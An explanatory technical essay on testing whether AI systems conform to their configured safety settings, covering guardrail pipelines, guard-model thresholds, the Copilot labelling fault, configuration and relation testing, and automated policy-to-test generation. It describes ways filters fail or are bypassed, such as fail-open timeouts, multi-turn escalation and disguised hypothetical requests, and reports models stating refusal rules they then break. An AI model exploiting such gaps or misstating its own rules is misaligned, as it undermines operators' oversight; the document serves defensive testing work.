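# Testing whether deployed AI systems conform to their configured safety policies

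## What a safety setting is and what it means to conform to it

A safety setting is any value that the operator of an AI system can choose to change what the system allows or blocks. The operator is the company or agency that runs the system for its users. A setting can be a number, a page of rules in ordinary English, or a level, such as a low, medium or high filter for hate speech. Conformance means that the running system does what these settings specify, and an operator cannot establish this by looking at the settings page.

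A fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and files to answer employees' questions, shows why. Administrators can keep Copilot away from sensitive material with a data loss prevention policy, which typically excludes every email or document labelled "Confidential". Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) gives the chronology. Customers first reported on 21 January 2026 that Copilot Chat was using labelled emails anyway. Microsoft's advisory of 3 February attributed this to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, and a fix was rolling out by 10 February. Other folders seem to have been unaffected, but sent mail often contains whole threads, and TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that these presumably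 included incoming messages.

Microsoft confirmed the fault in a statement quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*. It said that nobody had gained access to information they were not already authorised to see, and that its "access controls and data protection policies remained intact". The second claim is probably true. An administrator who opened the policy during those weeks would have found the right rule, switched on, with the right label. Only a test of behaviour could have exposed the problem, and a simple one would have been enough. After the fix had arrived, Office365ITPros sent a labelled message about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot Chat about it. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the content.

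### The path of a request

Suppose a chain of clinics runs a chatbot that may help with locations and appointments but may not diagnose or recommend prescriptions. *Compass* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a scenario much like this to test whether models follow an organisation's own rules. A user types, "I've had a sore throat for a week. Is it strep?"

The clinic's application attaches the operator's instructions, called the system prompt, to the message. Here they include the rule against diagnosis. Before the main model answers, an input filter checks the message. The filter usually consists of one or more guard models, separate models that decide whether a request or a reply breaks the policy. Some guard models score the message for each kind of harm, and the platform blocks it if a score reaches a threshold. Others read a written policy each time they make a decision. According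 to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the filter in Amazon's service checks the input against all the configured policies in parallel. If one of them triggers, the user gets a prewritten refusal and the platform discards the main model's work. The standard harm filters would let this message about a sore throat through because it is neither hateful nor violent. At this stage, only a guard model that had the clinic's own rule would stop it.

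The main model then reads the instructions and the message and writes an answer. At this point the rule against diagnosis works only if the model follows it. An output filter then checks the answer and may block it or mask details such as phone numbers before it reaches the user. In some systems, called agents, the model also uses tools such as a search engine or a database. For agents, Microsoft offers two more checkpoints, one on what the agent sends to a tool and one on what the tool returns.

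Each checkpoint works from partial information. In Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints*, the input guard model receives only the text of the latest user message, without the operator's instructions, earlier turns or attachments. If the user follows up with "So how many should I take a day?", the guard model must judge that sentence alone. Databricks warns that its guardrails cannot detect patterns spread over several messages, such as gradual escalation.

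Several parties share control of the path. The model's developer fixes some protections for everyone. According to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, nobody can disable the built-in protections of Gemini models against child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. The cloud platform runs the filters and limits how far operators can loosen them. Microsoft, for instance, lets only approved customers turn off its harm filters. The platform may also replace the models behind the filters. AWS does so automatically and advises customers to keep testing. The operator writes the instructions, chooses the thresholds and attaches filters to models. An operator who chooses nothing gets the default, which is "Off" for the adjustable filters on Gemini 2.5 and later models, according to Google's *Safety settings*. Users seldom control anything, but in the Copilot case they applied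 the email label that the operator's rule looked for.

These layers can also override one another. When an operator gives an agent its own guardrail (Microsoft's word for a named collection of controls), it fully replaces the underlying model's guardrail. In an example from Microsoft, the model's guardrail filters inputs and outputs for violence. The agent's guardrail sets a different violence level for both and has no violence control on tools, so the agent's tool calls aren't scanned for violence. A header on a single request can also override the deployment's guardrail, according to Microsoft's configuration guide. A tester therefore has to work out first which configuration applies to the request being tested.

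### Conformance as a relation

Let *c* be the configuration in force, *x* the input (the whole conversation so far, with any files), and *P*(*c*, *x*) the set of outcomes that the configuration permits for that input. The system conforms on the pair (*c*, *x*) if the outcome it produces, *y*, belongs to *P*(*c*, *x*). The conformance rate over many inputs is the share of pairs on which the system conforms. A language model can respond to the same input differently on different runs, so even a single pair may need several runs, which give a conformance rate for that pair.

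*P* is a set because there are many acceptable ways to handle the sore throat. The chatbot may decline, or decline and offer an appointment, but it must not decline and then name the likely infection anyway. Choi and colleagues account for this in their scoring. They divide an organisation's policy into lists of permitted and prohibited behaviours, and a language model judges whether each reply refused the request and whether it kept to the policy. A permitted request counts as handled correctly only if the chatbot answered it within the policy. A prohibited request counts only if the chatbot refused and the refusal itself kept to the policy. Their Policy Alignment Score is the fraction of requests handled correctly. They report it separately for permitted and prohibited requests, so a chatbot that refused everything would score zero on the permitted ones.

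When *P* includes a severity threshold, its definition must settle whether the system only has to act correctly on the scores it assigns, or whether those scores must also match the published severity descriptions. Microsoft's descriptions, for example, place violent fantasies and threats at "medium". Suppose an operator blocks violence from medium upward, but the guard model rates a plain threat as "low", so the threat passes. The system conformed under the narrower definition, because it applied the threshold to the score, but failed under the wider one, because the threat is medium under the published description. The narrower definition is worth checking, but almost any working filter will satisfy it, so an operator who wants threats kept out needs the wider one.

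Under either reading, conformance is different from safety. During the labelling fault, Copilot broke its configured policy but, by Microsoft's account, showed nobody anything they lacked permission to see. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) reports that Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to see, but that security experts worry about how much that includes. In that case Copilot follows its policy but the policy is lax, so a conformance test would correctly pass the system.

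### Three ways for a setting to fail

A setting can fail because the system never applies it, because a model applies it but misjudges the case, or because the setting does not express what the operator meant.

Copilot failed to apply the rule, and an outage can cause the same failure. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or too slow, the request still completes, without filtering. The response carries the ordinary success code, and the only sign of trouble is an error message in a field that the application has to check. Databricks instead blocks the request when a guardrail fails. MuleSoft, whose gateway software can call Amazon's guardrails, lets the operator choose. It rejects the request by default, but an option called "Fail Open" lets traffic through unmoderated.

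Forgetting to turn off a trial mode has the same effect. Databricks's "Log" mode and the "detect" mode described in AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* both record what the guardrail finds but block nothing. Some controls also have no effect in certain places. Microsoft's groundedness check, which tests whether an answer is supported by the supplied documents, does nothing on agents, but an operator can still attach a guardrail containing it to one. Faults of this kind usually affect a whole class of requests, such as those involving one folder or one agent, so a few well-chosen tests should find them. Timeouts are harder to find because they are intermittent.

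A model can misapply a policy that is in its instructions, and how often it does so varies with the type of request. Choi and colleagues put the policies of eight simulated organisations into the instructions of seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Averaged over the eight organisations, the models correctly handled between 97.5% and 99.8% of plainly permitted requests, but only 13% to 40% of plainly prohibited ones. When the researchers disguised the prohibited requests, for example as hypotheticals, the models correctly handled 3% to 20%. These are 2025 models, so the figures may not describe current ones. Guard models also make errors. Microsoft trained and tested its text filters for the four main harm categories on eight languages, and cautions that accuracy may vary in others.

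A system can conform to its setting and still give the operator the wrong result if the setting does not express what the operator meant. For example, Google explains that "high" in the Gemini API's block settings refers to the probability that content is unsafe, though an operator who blocks only "high" might suppose it refers to serious harm. Google compares "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up". The first might get the higher probability, although many people would call the second more severe. On Google's enterprise platform, the meaning also depends on where the operator chooses the setting. By default, the programming interface uses both probability and severity, while the web console uses only probability, according to Google's *Safety and content filters*.

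A plainer defect is that Microsoft's overview, as of June 2026, had its restrictiveness labels backwards. It said the "Low" threshold flagged content of low severity and above but called it the least restrictive, and it said "High" flagged only the most severe content but called it the most restrictive. A filter that starts at low severity blocks the most. An older page, *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*, correctly called blocking at low, medium and high severity the "strictest" configuration. An operator who trusted the newer labels and chose "High" for a children's homework helper would get the loosest active filter available.

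Names can mislead in the same way. *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* (Bertram, 2026) describes rollouts that fail because files are labeled "Highly Confidential" but no Copilot rule covers that label. The software works as configured, but the operator never wrote the rule that the label's name suggests.

### Counting the errors

Misjudgements call for counting. Suppose a guard model checks 1,000 messages, and careful human readers agree that 50 of them break the policy.

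| | Guard model blocks | Guard model allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message breaks the policy | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Message is within the policy | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of violations that the guard model catches, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable messages that it blocks, here 38 out of 950, or 4%. Precision is the share of blocked messages that were violations, here 40 out of 78, or about 51%. Nearly half of the blocked messages were acceptable, even though the guard model blocks only 4% of acceptable messages, because acceptable messages are so much more common than violations. Accuracy hides these differences, since the guard model classifies 952 of 1,000 messages correctly and a filter that blocked nothing would classify 950 correctly.

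Precision also depends on how often messages break the policy. If only 5 messages in 1,000 did, the same guard model, with the same recall and false-positive rate, would catch 4 violations and wrongly block about 40 acceptable messages. Its precision would fall to roughly 9%.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which here is 62.5%. It is useful for ranking guard models but less useful for choosing a setting. If the operator picks a stricter threshold that catches 46 of the 50 violations and wrongly blocks 95 acceptable messages, recall rises to 92%, the false-positive rate rises to 10%, and F1 drops to about 48%. The stricter threshold might still be the better choice for a service that handles messages about self-harm.

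The table does not show why the guard model missed the 10 violations, so the tester needs the logs to find out. If 4 of them got through during a timeout, a better guard model would not have stopped those 4. The table may also fail to reveal a badly worded setting if the human readers worked from the same wording as the guard model.

A guard model is well calibrated if, among messages it scores at about 0.9, about 90% break the policy. If 20 messages get that score and only 10 are violations, the model is overconfident at that score, and an operator who took 0.9 to mean "nearly certain" would block many more acceptable messages than expected. A score between 0 and 1 may look like a probability without being one. An answer in Microsoft's *OpenAI Content Filtering Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API* notes that the scores from OpenAI's moderation service "should not be interpreted as probabilities".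 Some systems don't use the score to decide what to block. Databricks, for example, has its guard models report a confidence with each verdict but blocks every message they flag, however low that confidence is.

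## The case for testing safety settings like software configuration

Engineers who run large online services change settings constantly, and they have learned not to trust a change just because the new value looks right. According to Meta's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*, more than 99% of the company's services take their settings from one internal system, and at peak times people and automated tools make several sets of changes per second. Meta treats safe configuration changes as one of its main defences against outages.

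The argument for testing AI safety settings the same way is that their operators are in much the same position. An operator who moves a hate speech filter from medium to low, or adds a sentence to a written policy, changes what a running system does without touching its code. The system can then behave wrongly even though the new value is valid, as in the Copilot fault. Software engineers already have methods for catching such faults before release and have measured how well those methods work.

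### A formal definition of conformance

Formal conformance testing developed around communication protocols, where equipment from different makers has to follow the same rules. *Conformance testing with labelled transition systems* (Tretmans, 1996) describes both specifications and products as states joined by labelled steps, and gives algorithms that generate tests from the specification. The best-known definition of conformance from this line of work is ioco, short for "input-output conformance".

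Let σ be a trace, meaning a sequence of inputs and outputs that the specification *s* allows. Let out(*s* after σ) be the set of outputs that the specification permits next, and out(*i* after σ) the set that the implementation *i* can actually produce next. Then

*i* ioco *s* if and only if out(*i* after σ) ⊆ out(*s* after σ) for every trace σ of *s*.

In words, after any exchange that the specification covers, the system may do only what the specification permits. The permitted outputs correspond to the set *P*(*c*, *x*), but the requirement now covers everything the system could do. A clinic chatbot therefore does not conform if it usually declines to diagnose a sore throat but occasionally names an infection.

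ioco counts silence as an output, so a filter that hangs and returns nothing fails unless the specification allows silence. It also demands nothing about exchanges that the specification leaves out. If the clinic's specification covers only questions about people, no answer about a dog's medicine can break it.

A tester builds each test step by step from the specification. At each step, the tester can stop, send an input the specification allows, or wait for an output. If the system produces an output the specification doesn't permit, the test ends in failure. These tests are sound, meaning that a conforming system never fails one, but no finite number of them can prove that a system with endless possible inputs conforms. Parts that conform separately can also form a system that doesn't, so an operator who has tested the guard model and the main model separately still needs to test them together.

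### What configuration tests caught

Few companies have a complete model of what their software may do, but most have many ordinary tests, which usually run with default settings. In *Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2020) rerun these tests with the values engineers are about to deploy.

The researchers first intercept the function a program uses to read its settings, so that each test receives the production values. Some tests make sense for only one value of a setting, because the programmer wrote that value into the test or assumed the default. To find these, the researchers try up to three other valid values, for example by doubling a number or changing a "yes" to a "no". If a test fails on a valid value, they stop using that test for that setting. The remaining tests should pass for every valid value. When an engineer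 proposes a change, only the tests that use a changed setting need to run.

The method produced 7,974 tests from five widely used cloud systems. The researchers reproduced 64 failures that users of those systems had reported, and the tests caught 62 of them, 51 without any manual rewriting. In 13 of the 64 failures, the new configuration value was valid and the fault lay in the code. The tests caught 11 of these 13, none of which could have been found by a tool that inspects only values.

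One such case involved Hadoop, a system for storing and processing large amounts of data. An administrator switched its authorization setting to "true", which was a valid value, but the change activated code containing a dormant bug, and a maintenance command stopped working. The Copilot fault was of the same kind. Generating the tests exposed 14 further bugs that nobody had known about, 12 of which had been in the code for more than five years.

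The method missed more when the researchers planted the errors. The tests failed to catch 300 of the 1,055 wrong values. In about three quarters of these cases, the existing tests never triggered the effect of the wrong value or had no check that would detect it. In the rest, the system corrected or hid the error.

The tests raised no false alarms on 92 configuration files from public software packages, but Sun and colleagues counted a failure as a genuine mismatch even when the value was correct in its original package. This was true of 76 of the 85 values that failed. Those 76 failed because the researchers ran the tests on their own server or against a newer version of the software. An AI operator could get equally confusing results by testing in one cloud region while serving users from another that runs a different model version.

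In *Test Selection for Unified Regression Testing*, Wang, Lian and colleagues later proposed testing code changes together with changes to production settings, since either can cause a failure. Testing both matters even more to an AI operator, because the cloud platform may replace a guard model even when the operator has changed nothing.

### From cloud software to an AI system

Each part of a configuration test has a counterpart in an AI system.

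| Configuration testing | AI system | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter | A safety setting | The violence filter |
| Value | The chosen level, score or text | Block from medium severity upward |
| Test case | A conversation sent along the whole path | A plain threat |
| Oracle | Whatever decides if the outcome was right | The published severity descriptions |
| Regression run | A rerun of earlier tests after a change | The platform replaces the guard model |

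The oracle takes the most work to carry over. Public safety benchmarks usually attach a fixed expected answer to each prompt, often "refuse". That answer depends on a particular strictness, just as many of the old cloud tests depended on a default value. Sun and colleagues changed one such test, which checked that a web page header contained the default value, to check for the configured value instead.

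A tester can treat safety benchmarks in the same way by labelling a threat "medium severity" instead of "block". The filter should then block the threat if the threshold is low or medium, and allow it if the threshold is high. The tester can therefore use the same labelled collection for every level of the filter.

Choosing which tests to rerun is easy when each category has its own filter. After a change to the violence threshold, for example, testers can run the violence tests first. They can't narrow the choice this way with a written policy, because the guard model uses the whole policy for every decision. An edit to one rule might affect any verdict, so the safe choice is to rerun every test.

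### Relation tests

Labelling thousands of messages by severity is expensive, and reviewers will disagree about some of them. A relation test avoids this problem by checking whether the results of two runs stand in a known relation, which doesn't require knowing the right answer to either. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, used 36 relations to run about 560,000 tests of three language models on ordinary language tasks. The method also suits safety settings well, because the meaning of a setting implies several relations.

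Raising a filter's strictness should never unblock a message. A tester might send "I'll be waiting outside his office with a bat" twice, first with the violence filter set to block only high severity and then with it set to block medium severity and above. If the first run blocks the message, the second must too. When the filter applies a numeric threshold to a stable score, this follows from arithmetic, so a failure points to a fault elsewhere, such as reversed labels or a setting that never reached the filter. An operator misled by the backwards labels in Microsoft's overview would have found the mistake with a few such pairs.

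When a policy is written in words, arithmetic doesn't guarantee that a more lenient policy will produce more lenient verdicts. One test is to send the same message about the bat to a guard model with a rule against "any threat" and then with a rule against "clear and serious threats". In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) ran tests of this kind on four small models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model read a safety policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, then decided whether the agent had behaved safely. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of the verdicts, and almost all the changes went from unsafe to safe, as expected.

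As a control, the researchers reworded the policy without changing its meaning, and three annotators certified that each rewrite was equivalent. These rewrites changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the changes that come from rerunning the same prompt. For three of the four models, moving the exceptions into a separate section at the front had the largest effect. The abstract's claim that the models react to real and cosmetic changes with "comparable strength" seems too harsh, since the smallest effect of a real change was 32%. The control is still valuable, because a guard model that ignored the policy entirely would pass every rewording test and fail the strict-to-lenient one.

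Changing the setting for one category should not affect the verdicts for other categories. To check this, the tester could send "Describe how the knife went in" with the sexual content filter at its loosest level and again at its strictest. The violence verdict must be the same both times. The tester has to compare the verdicts for each category, since the overall outcome may rightly change if a message is both violent and sexual.

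For a written policy, the guard model therefore has to report which rules a message breaks. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for guard models that read policies, surrounds the relevant rule with distractors and scores the model on the full set of violated rules. A tester could borrow this format, edit a rule about refunds, and check that the model still reports the same medical rule violation for a prescription request. The result may legitimately change if the rules refer to each other. Finding faults that appear only when several settings change at once requires a covering array, which packs many combinations of settings into a small number of configurations.

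The order of the rules should not matter either, unless the policy gives it a meaning. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) shuffled the rules given to several guard models. The accuracy of DynaGuard-8B, a model trained to apply custom policies, fell from 81.7% to 74.2%. GuardReasoner-3B's accuracy rose from 60.7% to 67.1%, which also shows sensitivity to order.

An omitted safety setting should behave like its stated default. On Gemini 2.5 and later models, for example, where the adjustable filters default to "Off", an operator could send "People from that town are all thieves" once with no safety settings and once with every adjustable filter set to "Off". The outcomes should match. The test takes only two requests and is worth repeating after each release, because the provider may change the default without the operator noticing.

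Finally, reversing a rule should reverse the verdict. If a shop's policy changes from "Do not discuss competitors' prices" to "You may discuss competitors' prices", the question "Is this phone cheaper across the road?" should go from blocked to allowed. In a close variant of this test, Li and colleagues took conversations that broke a policy and deleted only the rules each one broke, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, switched its verdict correctly in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned before answering. DynaGuard-8B switched correctly in only 36%.

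The 64% is hard to interpret because Qwen3-4B identified violations poorly even when given the full policy (its F1 was about 27%, compared with 57% for DynaGuard). DynaGuard's result is worse and easier to interpret. The guard model would often keep enforcing a rule after an operator deleted it.

Operators probably add exceptions to rules more often than they reverse them, and tests can reflect that. *SingGuard* (2026), which presents a guard model for text and images, describes making training examples by widening a rule, adding an exemption or changing which rule takes priority, then working out the correct verdict again under the edited policy. The same edits would make good test pairs.

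Relation tests cannot replace labelled cases. A filter that blocked every message would satisfy the relations about strictness, separate categories and defaults, and would fail only the reversal test.

### Turning a policy into tests

The labels on test cases have to come from a specification. Platforms publish descriptions of their severity levels, but an operator with a written policy has to derive test cases from prose. *Inverting the Shield* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents POLARIS, a system that automates most of this work.

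POLARIS first splits each policy statement into single prohibitions. "Do not distribute drugs or firearms" becomes one rule about drugs and another about firearms. A language model then picks out who is acting, what they do and what they do it to, and translates the rule into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about all or some things. For "Do not compromise the privacy of others", the result is

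∀*p* ∀*x* ∀*y* (User(*x*) ∧ Person(*y*) ∧ Privacy(*p*, *y*)) → F(Compromise(*x*, *p*)).

This means that a user *x* is forbidden (F) to compromise any private matter *p* of a person *y*.

Next, POLARIS combines the rules into a graph in which actions connect people and objects. It merges near-synonyms such as "client" and "user", and a language model adds links that the policy does not state, such as one between privacy and medical records. Random walks through the graph then produce scenarios, such as a path from privacy to medical records to unauthorised access. Finally, a language model turns each scenario into a prompt with an innocent-looking setting. In one example, an analyst is working from home, the secure connection has failed, and the user asks how the analyst could still get the company's salary report.

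Each prompt is generated from a numbered rule, so a tester can measure clause coverage, the percentage of rules for which the suite contains at least one violating prompt. Lu and colleagues took policies from nine AI companies and prohibitions from four Chinese regulatory documents, and POLARIS covered 100% of the clauses in all 13 sources for which they report results. HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, covered 77% of the clauses in OpenAI's policy, and a smaller collection called MaliciousInstruct covered 46%. Generating 28,660 prompts took under five hours and cost about $70.

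Full coverage is a modest result for POLARIS because it writes its prompts from the clauses themselves. AirBench 2024, a benchmark also based on regulations and company policies, had already covered every clause in nine of the 13 sources. Counting a clause as covered when it has only one prompt is also a lenient standard. The measure is most useful to an operator for finding rules that nobody has tested.

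Mistral-7B gave violating answers to 13,722 of the generated prompts, compared with 2,850 from AirBench, according to the judge model GPT-5-mini. But the researchers count failures instead of failure rates, which favours a large generated suite over a smaller fixed one. The counts also depend heavily on the judge: for Google's Gemma-7B, one judge found 1,264 failures and another found 5,492. The main experiments used only small models, most of them from 2023 or 2024, so the numbers are a poor guide to current systems.

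A more basic problem with treating these results as evidence of non-conformance is that the policies came from many companies, including competitors of the firms that made the models. Mistral-7B can answer a request that Baidu's user agreement prohibits without breaking its own operator's policy. To test conformance, an operator would have to run POLARIS on its own policy, against a system configured with that policy. It would also have to add permitted requests, as Choi and colleagues did, because POLARIS generates only requests that violate the policy.

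The translation into logic introduces some errors too. A language model judged 92% of the formulas correct on average, but only 78% of those from China's rules on synthetic media. When a language model wrote harmful prompts directly from the policy text, without the logic step, 88.9% matched the policy, compared with 92.9% for the full system. An operator with a short policy could reasonably start with the simpler method and keep a record of which rule each prompt came from.

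### Asking the model for its rules

Many restrictions on an AI system come from the main model's training and don't appear in any document the operator wrote. For these, *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the safety claims in a model's published documentation. A more direct approach is to ask the model about its restrictions.

*Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) tested whether GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama-3.3-70B and o4-mini follow the rules they state. For each of 45 categories of harm, every model answered five questions about what it refuses, what it allows and whether the phrasing of a request matters. A judge model sorted the answers into absolute rules (always refuse), conditional rules (refuse unless a stated condition holds) and adaptive rules (phrasing also matters), and marked answers that were too vague to test as opaque. The models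 then received prompts from three public benchmarks in fresh conversations, and a fixed procedure compared their behaviour with their stated rules, giving 47,496 observations.

| Model | Share of scored cases in which behaviour matched the stated rule | Categories with an absolute rule | Categories with no testable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 80% | 20 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 55% | 9 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29% | 34 | 0 |
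| Llama-3.3-70B | 25% | 36 | 0 |

The percentages are averages over categories. In most of the 14,072 violations, a model had stated that it would refuse every request of some kind and then complied with one. For example, DeepSeek-V3.1 stated an absolute rule against religious proselytising but wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism when asked. All four models stated the same type of rule in only five of the 45 categories.

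The size of the gap is open to doubt. About three quarters of the observations came from harmful prompts reworded with misspellings, dialect or translation. GPT-4.1 refused 67% of the original prompts but only 23% of the reworded ones. Mittal identified refusals mainly by searching for 48 phrases, and the paper's examples of these are in English. If they all are, a refusal in Chinese could have counted as compliance. The judge was DeepSeek-V3.1, which the paper describes as external even though it is one of the four models under test. A second judge, GPT-4o, agreed with 87% of its classifications, so this overlap probably matters less.

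A model's description of itself would be a bad specification even if the gap were much smaller. DeepSeek's stated rule on proselytising was probably stricter than its developer wanted, so the description may be more at fault than the behaviour. An operator who wants proselytising blocked should write that rule down and test whether the model follows it.

### Where the analogy strains

A cloud system usually behaves the same way when given the same input and settings. If a configuration test starts failing after a change, the engineer can blame one of the changed values, unless the test is flaky, meaning its result varies for no visible reason. Almost every test of a language model is flaky to some degree. Taken literally, ioco would fail every language model, because a model that picks its words partly at random can produce nearly any text with some tiny probability. Testers have to use a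 conformance rate instead.

Weng and colleagues show how to separate the effect of a policy edit from run-to-run variation in relation tests. They ran each prompt three times and measured how often two runs disagreed, then subtracted that figure from the share of verdicts that changed when they edited the policy. If an edit changes 7% of verdicts and a plain rerun changes 3%, the edit accounts for about 4 percentage points. The subtraction works for averages but does not show which verdicts changed because of the edit, so an engineer looking at a single failed pair still has to rerun that pair.

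The vocabulary of policies is a harder problem, because words like "harassment" and "medical advice" lack the exact meaning of a cloud setting such as a port number. Translating a rule into logic does not help much. The formula for the privacy rule, for example, contains the predicate "Compromise", which is as vague as the English verb. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that models used as judges disagree about what a safe response is. In one category, a Claude Haiku model rated most responses unsafe on the grounds that no language model should give advice of that kind in regulated fields, but the other judges did not share this view.

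Even a precisely worded policy may be impossible to enforce without error. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a model able to produce any text, a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. For some exactly defined policies, no such algorithm exists. This rules out a general guarantee, but tests can still measure how often a given filter errs.

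Vagueness may also affect fewer cases than critics of the analogy fear. ASSEBench, one of the collections that Weng and colleagues used, has two human labels for each safety record, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient one. The two labels differ for only about 10% of records. If an operator's traffic is similar, most test cases can have a definite right answer. The operator can leave the disputed cases out of the pass-or-fail suite and use them to find policy sentences that need rewriting.

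## Numeric thresholds and written policies, and the case for each

The clinic's rule against diagnosis is written as a sentence, while its violence filter is set by choosing a level from a menu. Guard models use both to decide whether to block a message, but they reach that decision in different ways. The difference matters to a tester because it determines what changing the setting can do.

### How two token scores become a decision

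A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Before each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score. When a guard model only has to answer whether a message breaks the rules, two of those raw scores matter. Let *a* be the raw score of the token "unsafe" and *b* the raw score of the token "safe". The softmax formula turns them into a number between 0 and 1:

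*s* = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)) = 1 / (1 + exp(*b* − *a*)).

*s* depends only on the gap between the two raw scores. It is 0.5 if they are equal and about 0.80 if the "unsafe" score is 1.4 higher. The system blocks a message if *s* ≥ τ, where τ is the threshold, so a message with an *s* of about 0.80 is blocked at a threshold of 0.7 and passes at 0.9.

*Using Foundation Models to Detect Policy Violations with Minimal Supervision* (2023) describes an early version. The researchers worded their prompt so that the model's first token was always "Yes" or "No", and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. A cut-off of 0.5 reproduces the model's own answer, and any other cut-off makes the filter stricter or looser. The scores correlated well with the average verdict of human raters, so the researchers suggested sending only the uncertain cases to people.

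Google's ShieldGemma guard models, described in *ShieldGemma* (2024), use a version with two adjustments:

*s* = (exp(LL(Yes)/*T*) + α) / (exp(LL(Yes)/*T*) + exp(LL(No)/*T*) + 2α).

LL(Yes) is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to "Yes". Raising *T* above 1 or α above 0 pulls every score towards 0.5. Google's published results use *T* = 1 and α = 0, which is the plain softmax. These settings affect which messages a copied threshold blocks. If the model gives "Yes" 80% and "No" 20%, the plain softmax score is 0.80, but *T* = 2 lowers it to 0.67. A threshold of 0.7 would therefore block the message at *T* = 1 and allow it at *T* = 2.

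ShieldGemma checks one kind of harm per request. The prompt contains a short definition, such as Google's definition of hate speech, and the model judges whether the message violates it. The researchers took the highest score across all the harms to get one overall verdict. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) applies the same formula to images, again with one policy per request. Both models therefore take a short written policy as input, even though they are built to output numbers. But Google trained ShieldGemma on a fixed set of definitions, so the threshold is the natural thing for an operator to adjust.

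### What cloud platforms put on the dial

Operators on the large cloud platforms usually choose a level instead of a numeric threshold. Microsoft's classifiers sort text into four severity levels (safe, low, medium and high) for each of four harms, and the operator picks the level at which blocking starts. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* lists medium as the default for both prompts and replies. For image models, the default is low, according to Microsoft, so those filters start blocking at milder content.

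Google scores content in each category for how likely it is to be harmful and how severe the harm would be, and divides each score into four levels. In an example from Google's guide, the operator's instruction is "Be as mean as possible", and the user asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. All four filters are at their strictest setting. The harassment filter gives the reply a probability of 0.72 and a severity of 0.31, both medium, and blocks it even though it targets no person.

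Google's documentation is inconsistent about which scores the filter uses by default. The guide says that the programming interface uses both probability and severity, while the *SafetySetting* reference, which Google no longer updates, lists probability alone. The guide is probably right, and an operator can check with a reply like one in Google's samples, whose hate speech rating is negligible for probability but low rather than negligible for severity. At the strictest setting, a filter that uses both scores should block such a reply, while one that uses only probability should let it through.

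Amazon's filters assign a confidence level to each category of harmful content. In an example from AWS, a single statement is classified as hateful with high confidence, violent with medium confidence and insulting with low confidence. The operator chooses a filter strength for each category and, according to AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters*, can set different strengths for prompts and replies.

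| Platform | What the levels measure | Strictest setting | Loosest active setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Severity | Low | High |
| Google | Probability, or probability and severity | Block most | Block few |
| Amazon | Confidence | High | Low |

"High" is therefore the strictest choice at Amazon and the loosest at Microsoft. An operator who copies the levels across when moving an application from one to the other would reverse the policy. Microsoft's own configuration guide mistakenly advises operators to "start restrictive" by beginning with higher severity thresholds, which are the permissive ones.

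### How a guard model reads a written policy

A conventional classifier infers a policy's boundary from thousands of examples that people have labeled under that policy; the policy text itself is not an input. If the policy changes, someone has to label new examples and retrain the classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) starts from this point and announces two guard models that anyone can download and run, which take the policy as an input alongside the content.

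For each message, gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies, then gives a verdict. The operator chooses the verdict's format, which can be a single digit or a record that names the broken rule and briefly justifies the verdict. The operator also sets the reasoning effort to low, medium or high, so the configuration to test is the policy text plus the effort level. OpenAI developed the models from Safety Reasoner, an internal tool it trained by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts.

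OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives results for a test in which the models received several policies at once and had to apply every one correctly. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model did so for 46.3% of the inputs, the smaller one for 43.6% and Safety Reasoner for 52.2%. These figures understate the models' accuracy on individual policies. A model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven independent policies would get all seven right only 48% of the time. Still, an operator who loads several policies into one prompt should expect at least one wrong verdict on many messages.

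DynaGuard, from the University of Maryland and the bank Capital One, is smaller and faster. Its prompt, which *SafePyramid* reproduces, contains a numbered list of rules and a transcript. The model answers "PASS" if the chatbot broke no rule and "FAIL" if it broke any. The operator can get a quick answer or a reasoned one by choosing the tag that starts the model's output (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, *DynaGuard*, 2025). In the quick mode, the model can add an explanation after its verdict. Having the largest version reason before giving its verdict raised its average F1 across seven benchmarks by only 1.3 points, so the quick mode will do for many operators.

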